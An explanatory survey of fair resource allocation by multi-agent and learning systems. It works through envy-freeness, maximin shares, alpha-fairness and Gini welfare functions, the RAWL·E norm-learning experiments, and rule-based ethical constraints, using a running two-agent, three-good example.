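# Ethical Resource Allocation by Multi-Agent Systems: Stakeholder Preferences, Ethical Constraints and Verification

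## What a multi-agent allocation problem is, and what "fair" can mean in it

Multi-agent resource allocation means dividing scarce items among several parties, with computer programs making some or all of the decisions. The items may be tasks, hours of computing time, hospital appointments or seats on a course. In *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues describe a field shared by computer scientists, who mostly study how to find an allocation, and economists, who study what makes an allocation good.

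Both questions arise together in real cases. *Multiagent resource allocation* (Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, 2005) describes two. In the first, several countries or companies jointly fund an Earth observation satellite and then compete for its resources, and each should get benefits roughly in proportion to its investment. In the second, airlines compete for runways, and the airport wants a scheme that wastes no runway time, treats the airlines evenly over the long run and resists manipulation.

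### Agents, resources and allocations

Here, an *agent* is a program that chooses actions. A *stakeholder* is a person or group whom the outcome affects, whether or not any agent acts for them. *Resources* are the things to divide. Some, such as money and electricity, can be split in any proportion, while others, such as a kidney or a seat on a course, must go whole to one party or to nobody. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains that indivisible goods are harder to divide because, if there is one valuable item, the outcome is unfair to everyone who doesn't get it. An *allocation* states who gets which resources, and a party's *bundle* is the set of resources it gets. An allocation is *complete* if it hands out everything and *partial* if it leaves something over.

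A *utility* is a number that measures how good an allocation is for one agent or stakeholder. Twenty goods can form more than a million bundles, too many to rate one by one, so researchers often assume that utilities are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of what its goods are worth singly. This assumption fails for goods that depend on each other (a ventilator is of little use without a nurse to run it) or replace each other (a second copy of a textbook adds little). Many models also leave out externalities, where one party's utility depends on what the others get. For example, a network connection loses value when too many users share it. Reported utilities may also be false, because an agent may misreport them if it gains by doing so.

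An agent can be an allocator, a recipient or a representative, and these roles can overlap. An *allocator* decides an allocation for others. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, study language models in this role, which they call that of a social planner, and distinguish it from studies in which a model plays a game for its own payoff. A *recipient* gets a share itself, as a delivery robot gets a charging slot. A *representative* argues, bids or chooses on behalf of a stakeholder. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a human and an agent working as a pair, with the agent acting for its human. Their example of a smart-home agent that decides when to put the heating on combines two roles, because the agent allocates warmth and also represents several residents who want different temperatures.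 Where a recipient is a piece of software, its utility is usually a proxy for what some person needs the software to do, and that person is the one who matters ethically.

There are two basic designs. In a centralised design, a single allocator collects information about preferences and decides. In an auction, for example, bidders report their preferences through bids, and the auctioneer picks the outcome. In a distributed design, the allocation emerges from a series of local deals or choices by many agents. This suits cases where no one can know everything relevant. Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of grid computing, which pools machines from many owners and where assuming complete knowledge of all the goods and bids would be unrealistic.

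Programmers write some agents' decision rules by hand. Other agents learn theirs, commonly through reinforcement learning. An agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*, and training usually begins with a bad one. At each step the agent observes the situation, takes an action and gets a *reward*, a number computed from the outcome using the designers' formula. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It tries to maximize the total of future rewards, normally with less weight on later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1. So if a delivery agent gets one point per parcel and nothing for serving all districts, training will push it toward the streets nearest the depot. Training is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's rewards depend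 on what the others do, and the others' policies keep changing.

### Two agents and three goods

A small example from Hosseini and Khanna shows how standards of fairness differ. Agent 1 values goods 1, 2 and 3 at 45, 20 and 35. Agent 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. Utilities are additive, so each agent values the three goods together at 100.

Comparing allocations requires some standards. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when no agent can do better without another doing worse. A *social welfare function* combines all the agents' utilities into one score for the allocation. Three common ones are *utilitarian* welfare (the sum of the utilities), *maximin* welfare (the smallest utility) and *Nash* welfare (the product of the utilities). An allocation is *envy-free* when no agent values another's bundle above its own. "Envy" here refers only to this comparison, made with the agent's own valuation,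 and not to a feeling. An allocation is *proportional* when each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of what all the goods together are worth to it.

The table lists all eight complete allocations, followed by two partial ones.

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Utilities | Sum | Product | Smallest | Pareto efficient | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | nothing | (100, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
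| 1, 3 | 2 | (80, 40) | **120** | **3,200** | 40 | yes | no |
| 1, 2 | 3 | (65, 25) | 90 | 1,625 | 25 | no | no |
| 2, 3 | 1 | (55, 35) | 90 | 1,925 | 35 | no | no |
| 1 | 2, 3 | (45, 65) | 110 | 2,925 | **45** | yes | no |
| 3 | 1, 2 | (35, 75) | 110 | 2,625 | 35 | yes | no |
| 2 | 1, 3 | (20, 60) | 80 | 1,200 | 20 | no | no |
| nothing | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 100) | 100 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 2 (3 left over) | (45, 40) | 85 | 1,800 | 40 | no | **yes** |
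| 3 | 1 (2 left over) | (35, 35) | 70 | 1,225 | 35 | no | no |

The sum of utilities is highest, at 120, when each good goes to the agent that values it most. Agent 1 then gets goods 1 and 3, agent 2 gets good 2, and the utilities are (80, 40). This allocation also has the highest product. The smallest utility is highest when agent 1 gets only good 1, which gives utilities of (45, 65). This maximin choice raises the smallest utility from 40 to 45, but it makes agent 1 the worse-off agent instead of agent 2.

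These two are both Pareto efficient, so efficiency gives no basis for choosing between them. Giving everything to one agent is also efficient, so efficiency alone is a poor standard of fairness.

No complete allocation is envy-free. When two agents divide all the goods, an agent does not envy the other exactly when its own bundle is worth at least half the total to it, which is 50 here. No single good is worth that much to either agent, so each would need at least two goods, and there are only three. No complete allocation is proportional either, for the same reason.

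Leaving good 3 unallocated, however, removes the envy. Agent 1 holds good 1, which it values at 45, and values agent 2's good at 20. Agent 2 holds good 2, which it values at 40, and values agent 1's good at 35. The utilities are (45, 40). This allocation is wasteful, since either agent could have had good 3 at no loss to the other. It is also not proportional, because both agents fall short of 50. Envy-freeness guarantees proportionality only when all the goods are allocated. Equal utilities do not guarantee envy-freeness. In the last row of the table, both agents get exactly 35, but agent 1 still envies agent 2, whose good it values at 45.

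People will throw away something useful to prevent envy, at least on paper. In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave 267 students at the University of Bonn a questionnaire about dividing hypothetical goods, and for most of the problems asked them to answer as impartial arbiters. In one problem, goods A and B were worth 49 and 46 to one person and 47 and 48 to the other, while good C was worth 5 to each. Of the students, 70.4% discarded C, which left utilities of (49, 48). Only 23.2% gave C to the second person for (49, 53), the allocation with both the highest sum and the highest minimum.

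Good C was worth little, though, so the same students might not throw away a good worth 35 to one person and 25 to the other. Herreiner and Puppe also concede that they cannot distinguish a dislike of envy from a dislike of inequality in their data. On another problem, with four goods and three people, an exactly equal allocation and an efficient, envy-free one tied for first place, with 26.2% of the students choosing each.

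### Weaker standards for goods that cannot be split

Proportionality goes back to the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus in the late 1940s and envy-freeness to George Gamow and Marvin Stern in 1958. Neither is much use as a requirement for indivisible goods, since an allocation that meets it may not exist. Amanatidis and colleagues note that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker standards that an allocator can reliably meet.

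The best known of these is *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), which allows an agent to envy another as long as removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. In the instance above, agent 2 envies agent 1 at (80, 40) because it values agent 1's goods, 1 and 3, at 60 together. Without good 1, that bundle is worth 25 to agent 2, less than the 40 it has, so the allocation satisfies EF1. The allocation (45, 65) also satisfies EF1, but (65, 25) does not, because agent 2 would still prefer agent 1's bundle after the removal of any single good.

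EF1 is easy to achieve. *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (2017) points to the method that children use to pick teams, in which agents take turns choosing their favourite remaining good. With two agents, the one that picks first never envies the other, because it chooses first in every round. The second agent may envy the first, but not if the first agent's opening pick is disregarded, because each of the second agent's picks comes before the first agent's next one.

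With the three goods, if agent 1 starts, it takes good 1, agent 2 takes good 2, and agent 1 gets good 3, for values of (80, 40). If agent 2 starts, it takes good 2, agent 1 takes good 1, and agent 2 gets good 3, for (45, 65). These are the same two allocations that rank differently by sum and by minimum, and here the result depends only on who goes first.

EF1 can be a weak guarantee when the good hypothetically removed is very valuable, such as a house. A stricter version, *envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX), requires that the envy disappear whichever good is removed, including the least valuable. The allocation (55, 35) shows the difference. Agent 2 holds good 1, which it values at 35, and envies the bundle of goods 2 and 3. Removing good 2 ends the envy, but removing good 3 leaves good 2, which agent 2 values at 40, so the allocation is EF1 but not EFX. For years nobody knew whether an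 EFX allocation always exists. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample with three agents and eight goods, but it depends on non-additive utilities. For additive utilities, the question remains open beyond three agents.

Another family of standards sets a threshold for each agent, regardless of what others get, and an allocation is fair if every agent reaches its own. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, call these standards share-based, as opposed to envy-based. Proportionality is one such standard, and the *maximin share* is a less demanding one. An agent's maximin share is the most it can guarantee itself if it must divide all the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and then receive the worst bundle.

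Agent 1's best split puts good 1 in one bundle and goods 2 and 3 in the other. It values these bundles at 45 and 55, so its maximin share is 45. Agent 2's best split separates good 2 from the other two goods and gives it a maximin share of 40. Among the complete allocations, only those with values (80, 40) and (45, 65) give both agents at least their maximin shares.

An allocation that gives every agent their maximin share always exists for two agents, but may not for three or more. In some three-agent instances, no allocation gives everyone more than 39/40 of their share. Heidari and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents with additive utilities, some allocation gives everyone at least 10/13 of their share, or about 77%. The previous best guarantee was just above three quarters.

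### Where ethics comes in

Only two allocations, (80, 40) and (45, 65), pass all these tests. Both are Pareto efficient and envy-free up to any good, and both give each agent at least its maximin share. They differ only in who gets good 3. If it moves from agent 1 to agent 2, agent 1 loses 35 units and agent 2 gains 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the total matters more than the position of the worst-off agent, which can't be calculated from the same six numbers.

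Choosing an allocation is only a computing problem if the standards all favour the same one. Otherwise, someone has to decide what the allocation is for. A designer who sets a program to maximise the sum has made that decision, perhaps without noticing. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, observes that different moral principles can give different answers in the same situation, and that every one of them has some counter-intuitive implications. The table also omits facts that may matter most, such as whether agent 2 represents someone who is ill or whether agent 1's owner paid for good 3.

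The standards also differ in what they assume. Herreiner and Puppe, in a separate paper on envy-freeness, distinguish criteria that compare one person's utility with another's, such as maximin, from criteria that use only each person's own valuation, such as envy-freeness. Calling 45 a better minimum than 40 assumes that a unit for agent 1 and a unit for agent 2 measure the same thing, an assumption that isn't needed to say that agent 2 envies agent 1.

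When an allocation seems wrong, the fault may lie in an agent's decision or in the system's rules. Woodgate and Ajmeri distinguish *micro ethics*, which concerns a single agent's decision, from *macro ethics*, which concerns the governance of the whole system, meaning its norms and how stakeholders with different values can shape them. When agents take turns, for example, each just picks its favourite remaining good, yet agent 1 ends up with 80 if it goes first and 45 if it goes second. If that is unjust, the injustice lies in the rule that set the order, and auditing either agent's choices would not reveal it.

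Work on language-model agents suggests that this distinction has some practical importance. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), designers of older multi-agent systems wrote norms for the whole system in formal logic and could prove that gridlock or the exhaustion of a resource would never occur if the agents obeyed. With language models, the norms are mostly in each agent's written instructions and training. The same survey cites experiments in which groups of these agents developed strong collective biases although no individual agent started with a preference. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that many risks come from agents acting together, or at cross-purposes, without collective oversight. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) studies moral judgement in groups of three models that discuss dilemmas over several rounds, because tests of single models can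 miss what happens in a group.

The ethics of individual agents can still affect the whole society. Woodgate reports simulations in which agents that each considered the worst-off produced fairer societies, with higher welfare and more cooperative norms, than agents that did not. The simulations used a simplified berry-harvesting world, and Woodgate lists more realistic scenarios as future work.

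The four main views on how to make an allocation ethically acceptable differ on how to allocate good 3. Optimisers would choose a social welfare function and give the good to whichever agent yields the higher score. Others would set rules that no gain in total utility may override, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone, and allow any allocation that follows them. On a third view, the system should learn its priorities from the people who will live with the result, not from its designers. On the fourth, each side's representative would bargain or argue over the good, and the outcome would be acceptable because the parties agreed to it.

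## Optimising a social welfare function

Proponents of optimisation hold that once a designer has chosen a social welfare function and the allocator has collected or estimated everyone's utilities, the only remaining task is to find the allocation that scores best.

The best argument for this view is that scarcity leaves no neutral option. In the three-good example, whichever agent gets good 3, the other goes without it. A designer who has the agents take turns, or serves them in order of arrival, still trades one party's interests against another's, but at a rate nobody has written down. A formula makes the rate explicit, so people can dispute it. If a unit for the worst-off person counts as much as three units for anyone better off, a patients' group can argue that it should count as much as five.

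A formula also applies the same trade-off rate in every case. Suppose one clinic takes six hours of appointments from well-served patients to give two hours to badly served ones, while another clinic in the same network refuses to take three hours to give two. If the clinics swapped policies, the badly served patients would still gain two hours, but the well-served would lose only three. An allocator that maximises one formula across both clinics always makes such improvements. A computer can also use the formula to score and compare far more allocations than any committee could, and learning agents can train on the scores.

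All this presupposes that one person's numbers measure the same thing as another's, which critics dispute, and that someone has picked the right formula.

### Two families of formula

Network engineers use *alpha-fairness* to decide how much bandwidth each user gets. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to learning agents. The allocator maximises the sum of x^(1 − α) / (1 − α) over all utilities x, or the sum of their logarithms when α = 1.

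The number α controls how quickly extra utility loses value as a party gets better off. One more unit for someone who already has x adds about 1/x^α to the score. At α = 0, every unit counts the same and the score is the plain sum of utilities. At α = 1, a unit for someone at 40 counts twice as much as a unit for someone at 80. The score is then the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, and maximising it is the same as maximising their product. As α grows without limit, only the smallest utility matters. The table applies this to the two allocations in the three-good example that the standards could not rank.

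| α | Worth of a unit at 40, relative to a unit at 80 | Score of (80, 40) | Score of (45, 65) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 110 | (80, 40) |
| 1 | 2 | 8.071 | 7.981 | (80, 40) |
| 2 | 4 | −0.03750 | −0.03761 | (80, 40) |
| 3 | 8 | −0.000391 | −0.000365 | (45, 65) |

When α is above 1, the scores are negative, but a higher score is still better. The two allocations nearly tie at α = 2, and their ranking reverses at about α = 2.07.

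To compute the *generalised Gini function*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort the utilities from smallest to largest, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. The weights are positive, sum to 1 and fall at every step, so the smallest utility counts most. With two agents, the only choice is the weight w on the worse-off agent, which must be above one half. Then (80, 40) scores 40w + 80(1 − w), and (45, 65) scores 45w + 65(1 − w). Both score 50 when w = 0.75, and (45, 65) scores higher when w is above that. The threshold is 0.75 because moving good 3 to agent 2 raises the smaller utility by 5 and lowers the larger one by 15, so the two allocations tie when the worse-off agent counts three times as much as the other.

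Because these weights depend on rank, an agent one unit behind gets the same priority as an agent a thousand units behind. Under alpha-fairness, priority grows with the gap. At α = 1, a unit for someone at 40 counts twice as much as a unit for someone at 80, and twenty times as much as a unit for someone at 800.

Siddique and colleagues require a formula to meet three conditions. The score should rise when someone gains and nobody loses (efficiency). It should also rise when a better-off party gives something to a worse-off one, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them (equity, or the Pigou–Dalton principle). And it should stay the same when two parties swap utilities (impartiality). The sum fails on equity because such a transfer leaves it unchanged. The minimum fails on efficiency because it doesn't change when anyone but the worst-off gains. The generalised Gini function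 meets all three conditions, as does alpha-fairness for positive utilities and any finite α above 0.

These properties still don't determine who should get good 3. Moving it from agent 1 to agent 2 isn't a pure transfer, because agent 2 gains less than agent 1 loses. The answer therefore depends on α or w, which the designer has to choose.

### From a formula to a learning agent

Xu and colleagues change what training maximises. An agent's *expected return* is the total future reward it can expect, and its *advantage* from an action is how much more return it can expect than if every agent followed the current policies. Ordinary cooperative training adds up the agents' estimated advantages. The alpha-fair version divides each agent's advantage by its expected return raised to the power α before adding them up.

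Suppose two agents have expected returns of 80 and 40, and an action would raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 2. The plain total is +1, so ordinary training makes the action more likely. With α = 1, each change is divided by that agent's expected return, so the total is 3/80 − 2/40 = −0.0125 and alpha-fair training makes the action less likely. The weights change during training, because an agent that falls behind has a smaller divisor and therefore more weight.

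A designer can also leave the agents selfish and use the formula to choose the order of play. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) add a mediator, a separate program that only chooses which agent moves first. It learns to maximise the smallest expected return in the group. In their example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. Whoever moves first gets their favourite and a payoff of 2, and the other does best to go along, for a payoff of 1. Over ten rounds, a permanent leader collects 20 and the follower 10, while players who alternate collect 15 each. The order of moves also decided who got 80 and who got 45 in the earlier example, where agents took turns picking goods.

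A third option is to correct an agent after training. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave the trained policy unchanged and add a small network that scores each available action by its effect on welfare. The method then raises the probability of higher-scoring actions. The network needs a record of what each party has received. If two parties have received 10 and 2 units so far, the next unit should go to the second, but if the totals are reversed, it should go to the first, even when the situation is otherwise identical.

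Choosing the right welfare function doesn't guarantee that training will reach a fair allocation. In one test, an agent harvested four crops, representing stakeholders, on a 10-by-10 grid. PPO, a standard training algorithm, was set to maximise the total and got 700.15 of its 700.32 points from a single crop. Correcting that policy afterwards raised the total to 804.14, but the worst-off crop still yielded only 0.03 points. Training PPO directly on the generalised Gini function raised the worst-off crop to 52.12 points but lowered the total to 483.12. Two other standard algorithms, trained directly on the same function, left the worst-off crop at 0.00 and 0.05 points.

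### Averages first, or the formula first

When outcomes depend on chance, a designer can apply the social welfare function to the parties' average results, which gives the *welfare of expected returns*, or apply it to each possible outcome and average the scores, which gives *expected welfare*. The two are always equal when the function is a sum, but they can lead to different choices when it favours equality.

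Suppose agent 1 gets good 3, agent 2 gets good 2, and a fair coin decides who gets good 1. Heads gives utilities of (80, 40) and tails gives (35, 75). Each agent's expected utility is 57.5, so the smallest expected utility is also 57.5, compared with a minimum of 45 under the best certain allocation, (45, 65). But the worse-off agent ends up with either 40 or 35, so the expected minimum is 37.5, which is lower than the minimum under either (80, 40) or (45, 65). A maximin designer who maximises the smallest expected utility will therefore toss the coin, while one who maximises the expected minimum will give good 3 to agent 2.

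Whether to judge an allocation by its expected or actual results depends partly on how often the situation recurs. If a coin toss decides every day which of two delivery robots gets a charging slot, each will get it about half the time in the long run, so it makes sense to judge the expected results. A coin toss between two patients for a kidney happens only once, and an even chance beforehand does nothing for the health of the patient who loses, although many people would still say that the toss treated both patients fairly.

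Siddique and colleagues argue in the inference-time paper that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fairness. That seems too strong, since expected welfare is the measure that falls when a single run ends unequally. Their own method doesn't quite follow this principle. It rewards each action for what it adds to welfare so far, and over a run these rewards sum to the welfare of what the parties actually received, so the method trains on expected welfare. The two measures are equal when outcomes are deterministic but can differ otherwise.

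The choice also affects whether an agent should randomise. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* reports that policies with some randomness can be fairer than policies without it. The coin toss for good 1 is a simple example, but only if the designer averages first. Xu and colleagues take a middle course by applying the formula to the expected returns from each starting position and then averaging over starting positions. Unequal luck during a run therefore does not change the score, but an unequal start lowers it.

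### Alpha-fair learning in two apple games

Xu and colleagues build on heterogeneous-agent trust region learning, an existing way to train agents with different policies toward one shared goal. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes earlier agents made in that round. A penalty discourages each agent from moving far from its previous policy. Xu and colleagues keep this procedure and make alpha-fair welfare the shared goal. They prove that welfare never falls from one round to the next, that it converges, and that any policies the training settles on form a Nash equilibrium.

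A Nash equilibrium usually means that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Here it means that no agent can raise the shared welfare score alone. So the proof doesn't show that a selfish agent would keep to its part. Nor does it show that the agents have found the best allocation, because an improvement might require two of them to change at once. It also assumes:

- finitely many states and actions;
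- rewards that are positive and bounded;
- agents that can see the whole state;
- policies that give every action at least a small probability;
- a chance for every agent to go first in the updates.

The proof covers an idealised algorithm that computes its quantities exactly. The experiments used two practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, which approximate it with neural networks.

The test environments are two grid games in which agents eat apples over 500 steps. In Common Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so greedy picking can leave the field permanently bare. In CleanUp, apples grow only while pollution in a river stays below a threshold, and an agent that cleans the river leaves the apples to others. The researchers tried α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and measured the total number of apples eaten and the Gini coefficient. For comparison, they trained ordinary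 HATRPO and HAPPO on the sum of rewards. They also ran FMAPPO, an earlier method of theirs that targets the α = 1 objective but has no such proof.

Higher values of α generally gave more equal results. In Common Harvest, the α-fair agents also ate slightly more apples than the agents trained on the sum. Aiming at fairness can't raise the largest possible total, so the agents trained on the sum must not have found the best policies for their own goal. FMAPPO did about as well as α-fair HATRPO on both measures, and it beat α-fair HAPPO on apples but not on equality. In CleanUp, the α-fair agents' advantage in apples was minimal, and FMAPPO seemed to do better than both new algorithms.

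The results are presented as learning curves, without a table of scores. The shaded bands show variation within a moving window of training, not between repeated runs, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference. The experiments provide some evidence that an alpha-fair objective reduces inequality, but little evidence that the proof makes the agents perform better.

Training deteriorated when α went above 1. The weights then fall almost entirely on the agents that are doing worst, and if those agents fail to explore or get stuck, the updates for the whole group become erratic. Smaller update steps only partly helped. The allocation (45, 65) scores higher than (80, 40) only when α exceeds 2.07, which is above every value in the experiment. A designer who wants the allocation that is better for the worst-off may therefore find it hard to train agents on the formula,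 even if it is easy to write down.

### RAWL·E: maximin inside each agent

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, give each agent its own concern for the worst-off, in place of a welfare score that the group shares. They take maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. Their reason for starting from a principle, and not from observed behaviour, is that agents that learn norms by copying others will copy unjust norms too. (Rawls himself put the principle forward for a society's institutions, not for every act of every member.)

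After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and receives a bonus of 0.4 if it has risen. In the paper's definition of the method, the agent receives a penalty of 0.4 if the lowest well-being has fallen, but in the account of the experiment, the penalty applies when the agent could have raised it and did something else. Another module records the agent's habits as if–then rules. A rule counts as a *norm* once 90% of the agents share it.

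Four agents forage on a small grid that starts with 12 berries, and they can eat berries or throw them to each other. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can harvest only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" version, each agent harvests its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Well-being is the number of days an agent has left to live, given its health and the berries it carries. The baseline agents learn in the same way but have no ethics module. The researchers ran 2,000 test episodes of at most 50 steps each, with these average results:

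| Measure | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by one agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
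| Length of episode in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The RAWL·E groups also used sharing norms more often. One such norm was for an agent with high health and a medium stock of berries to throw a berry when a neighbour had low well-being. By the paper's count, average use of these norms rose from 26.32 to 41.94 in the allotment version and from 14.61 to 26.58 in the other.

The clearest gains are in the lowest well-being and the distribution of well-being, which are close to what the bonus rewards. The differences in berries eaten, in total and by the agent that ate least, were not statistically significant. Since well-being counts berries in the bag as well as health, the agents may have evened out the berries they carried more than the berries they ate. The increase in survival time is statistically significant but tiny. It is also inconsistent with the published settings, because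 an agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step can't die within 50 steps, yet the average episode ended before then.

The rewards explain much of the behaviour. In the baseline group, an agent that holds a berry and isn't the worst-off gets 1.0 for eating it and 0.5 for throwing it. In the RAWL·E group, as the experiment is described, if throwing the berry would help the worst-off agent, the holder gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating it and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it. The ethics module therefore reverses which action has the higher immediate reward in this case.

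The researchers lowered the reward for eating in the RAWL·E group to offset the extra bonus, but left the reward for throwing at 0.5. This made sharing relatively more attractive even without maximin. No control group had the lower rewards alone, and none had a bonus for raising total well-being. The study therefore shows that agents with a built-in concern for others can develop norms of sharing, but not that maximin works better than some other form of concern.

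The agents also don't follow maximin strictly. They receive the same bonus whether the lowest well-being rises a little or a lot, and a large enough reward for something else would outweigh that bonus. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of method implicitly compares ethical and selfish goals by putting them on a single scale. They suggest combining it with explicit prevention of unethical outcomes.

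### Rights, desert and procedure

A common objection to all social welfare functions is that they depend only on utilities. Two allocations with the same utilities get the same score, even if one keeps a promise and the other breaks it. For example, maximin gives good 3 to agent 2 even if agent 1's owner paid for it. Impartiality requires the function to ignore who paid, since swapping the two agents' utilities must leave the score unchanged.

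A defender of optimisation can reply that the missing facts belong in the weights or the utilities. This sometimes works well for desert. Suppose two countries fund a satellite, and one pays twice as much as the other. If observing time is divisible and each hour is worth the same, an allocator that maximises 2 ln x + ln y, where x is the larger funder's hours and y the smaller funder's, gives the larger funder two thirds of the time. The weights express what each country has earned, and everyone can inspect them. But this depends on an agreed measure of contribution. If the parties disagree over whether effort, money or need should count, someone has to settle that before the allocator can run, and the main decision is then the choice of weights.

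The reply is weaker when the objection is about procedure. If an official takes a bribe to give agent 1 the good that a fair coin toss would have given it anyway, the utilities are the same as if the coin had been tossed. The designer could subtract something for the distress of the person who lost out, but the bribe wrongs that person even if they never find out about it. The designer could instead deduct points for bribery itself, which gives the right ranking, but only because the designer has already judged bribery to be wrong.

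A deduction from utility protects a right only until another agent's need outweighs it. Suppose the maximin allocator subtracts 6 from agent 1's utility if it gives away good 3. The allocation (45, 65) becomes (39, 65), its minimum falls below the 40 of (80, 40), and agent 1 keeps its property. But if agent 2 had valued good 2 at 36 instead of 40, the two allocations would come to (80, 36) and (39, 61), no other complete allocation would have a minimum above 35, and agent 1 would lose good 3. This may be the correct result for an optimiser, because agent 2's need was greater, but someone who thinks that agent 1 has a right to good 3 would say that the size of agent 2's need should not matter. A larger deduction makes such cases rarer, but one large enough to exclude them all is a hard constraint in practice, and the formula then only ranks the allocations that the constraint permits.

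## Binding agents by rules and constraints

Some ways of treating people seem wrong however much others would gain. For example, a hospital could shorten its waiting list by turning away patients who don't speak the local language, since their appointments take longer. An allocator that maximises total utility weighs the harm to these patients against the benefit to everyone else, and will turn them away if the waiting list is long enough. Someone who thinks the hospital should never do this wants a hard constraint, a rule that no gain elsewhere may outweigh.

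Rules also have practical advantages. A patients' group can read and debate a rule such as "Never use a patient's language to decide who gets an appointment" without knowing what α is. Nobody has to measure utilities to check the rule, and one breach proves that the system has failed, whereas a low welfare score might only mean a bad month. A separate program can enforce the rule even if nobody understands how the agent makes its decisions.

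These advantages are greatest for rules about conduct. A rule that guarantees a result, such as a utility of at least 45 for each agent in the three-good example, still needs the utility figures.

### Filters and priority orders

The simplest way to impose a rule is a filter. The program lists the available actions, removes every one that breaks the rule, and lets the agent choose among the rest according to its own goal. With a utility floor of 45 for each agent, only one of the eight complete allocations, (45, 65), is permitted, so an agent that maximises the sum must choose it over (80, 40) and lose 10 points of total utility. With a floor of 40, both are permitted and it picks (80, 40). With a floor of 50, the agent has no permitted action.

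A filter can also fail to prevent later breaches. Suppose the allocator hands out the goods one at a time under the floor of 45, and starts by giving good 3 to agent 1. Agent 1 now holds 35 and needs another good to reach the floor, which would leave agent 2 with a single good worth at most 40. A filter that checks only the current step would allow this first step, even though it makes a breach unavoidable.

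Ranking rules by priority can let an agent choose even when every option breaks a rule. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) give each ethical property a priority and a yes-or-no test for whether an action violates it. To compare two actions, their program counts each one's violations at the highest priority. The action with fewer violations wins, regardless of any violations at lower priorities. If the counts are equal, the program moves to the next priority level.

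In one of their examples, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would break the rule of truthfulness (priority 50), so the program selects the lie. The rule against lying needs no written exception, and the output still records the lie as a violation. The priorities only rank the rules, so no number of violations at priority 50 can outweigh one at priority 100.

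Designers can also mark a property as hard. Before applying priorities, the program ranks any action that breaks a hard property below every action that breaks none. This rule filters out actions that break hard properties unless every available action breaks one, in which case the program should report that no admissible action exists.

This has an odd result in Drechsler and Plump's sample policy, where non-discrimination is hard but protection of life is not, even though protection of life has the highest number. The program would choose an action that endangers someone's life over one that discriminates. They illustrate the hard rule with a case where discrimination would only spare someone a minor inconvenience, so the verdict looks obviously right. A designer should test a rule on the worst case before marking it hard.

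If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that the ethical model ranks neither above the other. A person can then choose, or the designer can add a property or a secondary goal. This is more transparent than a hidden tie-breaker, but allocation problems could produce many ties, because a yes-or-no test ignores how badly an action breaks a rule. With the earlier floor of 50, one property per agent and equal priority, each of the eight complete allocations leaves exactly one agent below 50, so all eight tie, including the one that gives agent 1 everything and agent 2 nothing.

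Adding a floor of 40 at a higher priority narrows the eight to (80, 40) and (45, 65). The choice between those two then has to be made some other way, and if that is a welfare function, the designer must again choose between the sum and the minimum.

*Formal Raising* is a proposal with a small C program and worked examples. Drechsler and Plump want such checks to shape a language model's training from the start, but they haven't trained one this way.

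### Penalties and the size they need

A learning agent usually has no list of actions labelled with their eventual consequences, so designers often subtract a penalty from its reward when it breaks a rule. An agent that maximises this reward will break the rule whenever it gains more than the penalty by doing so. Suppose an allocator maximises the sum of two people's utilities, minus a penalty P if either falls below a floor of 45. Utilities of (80, 40) score 120 − P and utilities of (45, 65) score 110, so the allocator respects the floor only if P exceeds 10, the total utility gained by breaking the rule. If all the utilities and the floor are ten times larger, P must exceed 100. In the original example, if a monitor catches only half the breaches, P must exceed 20.

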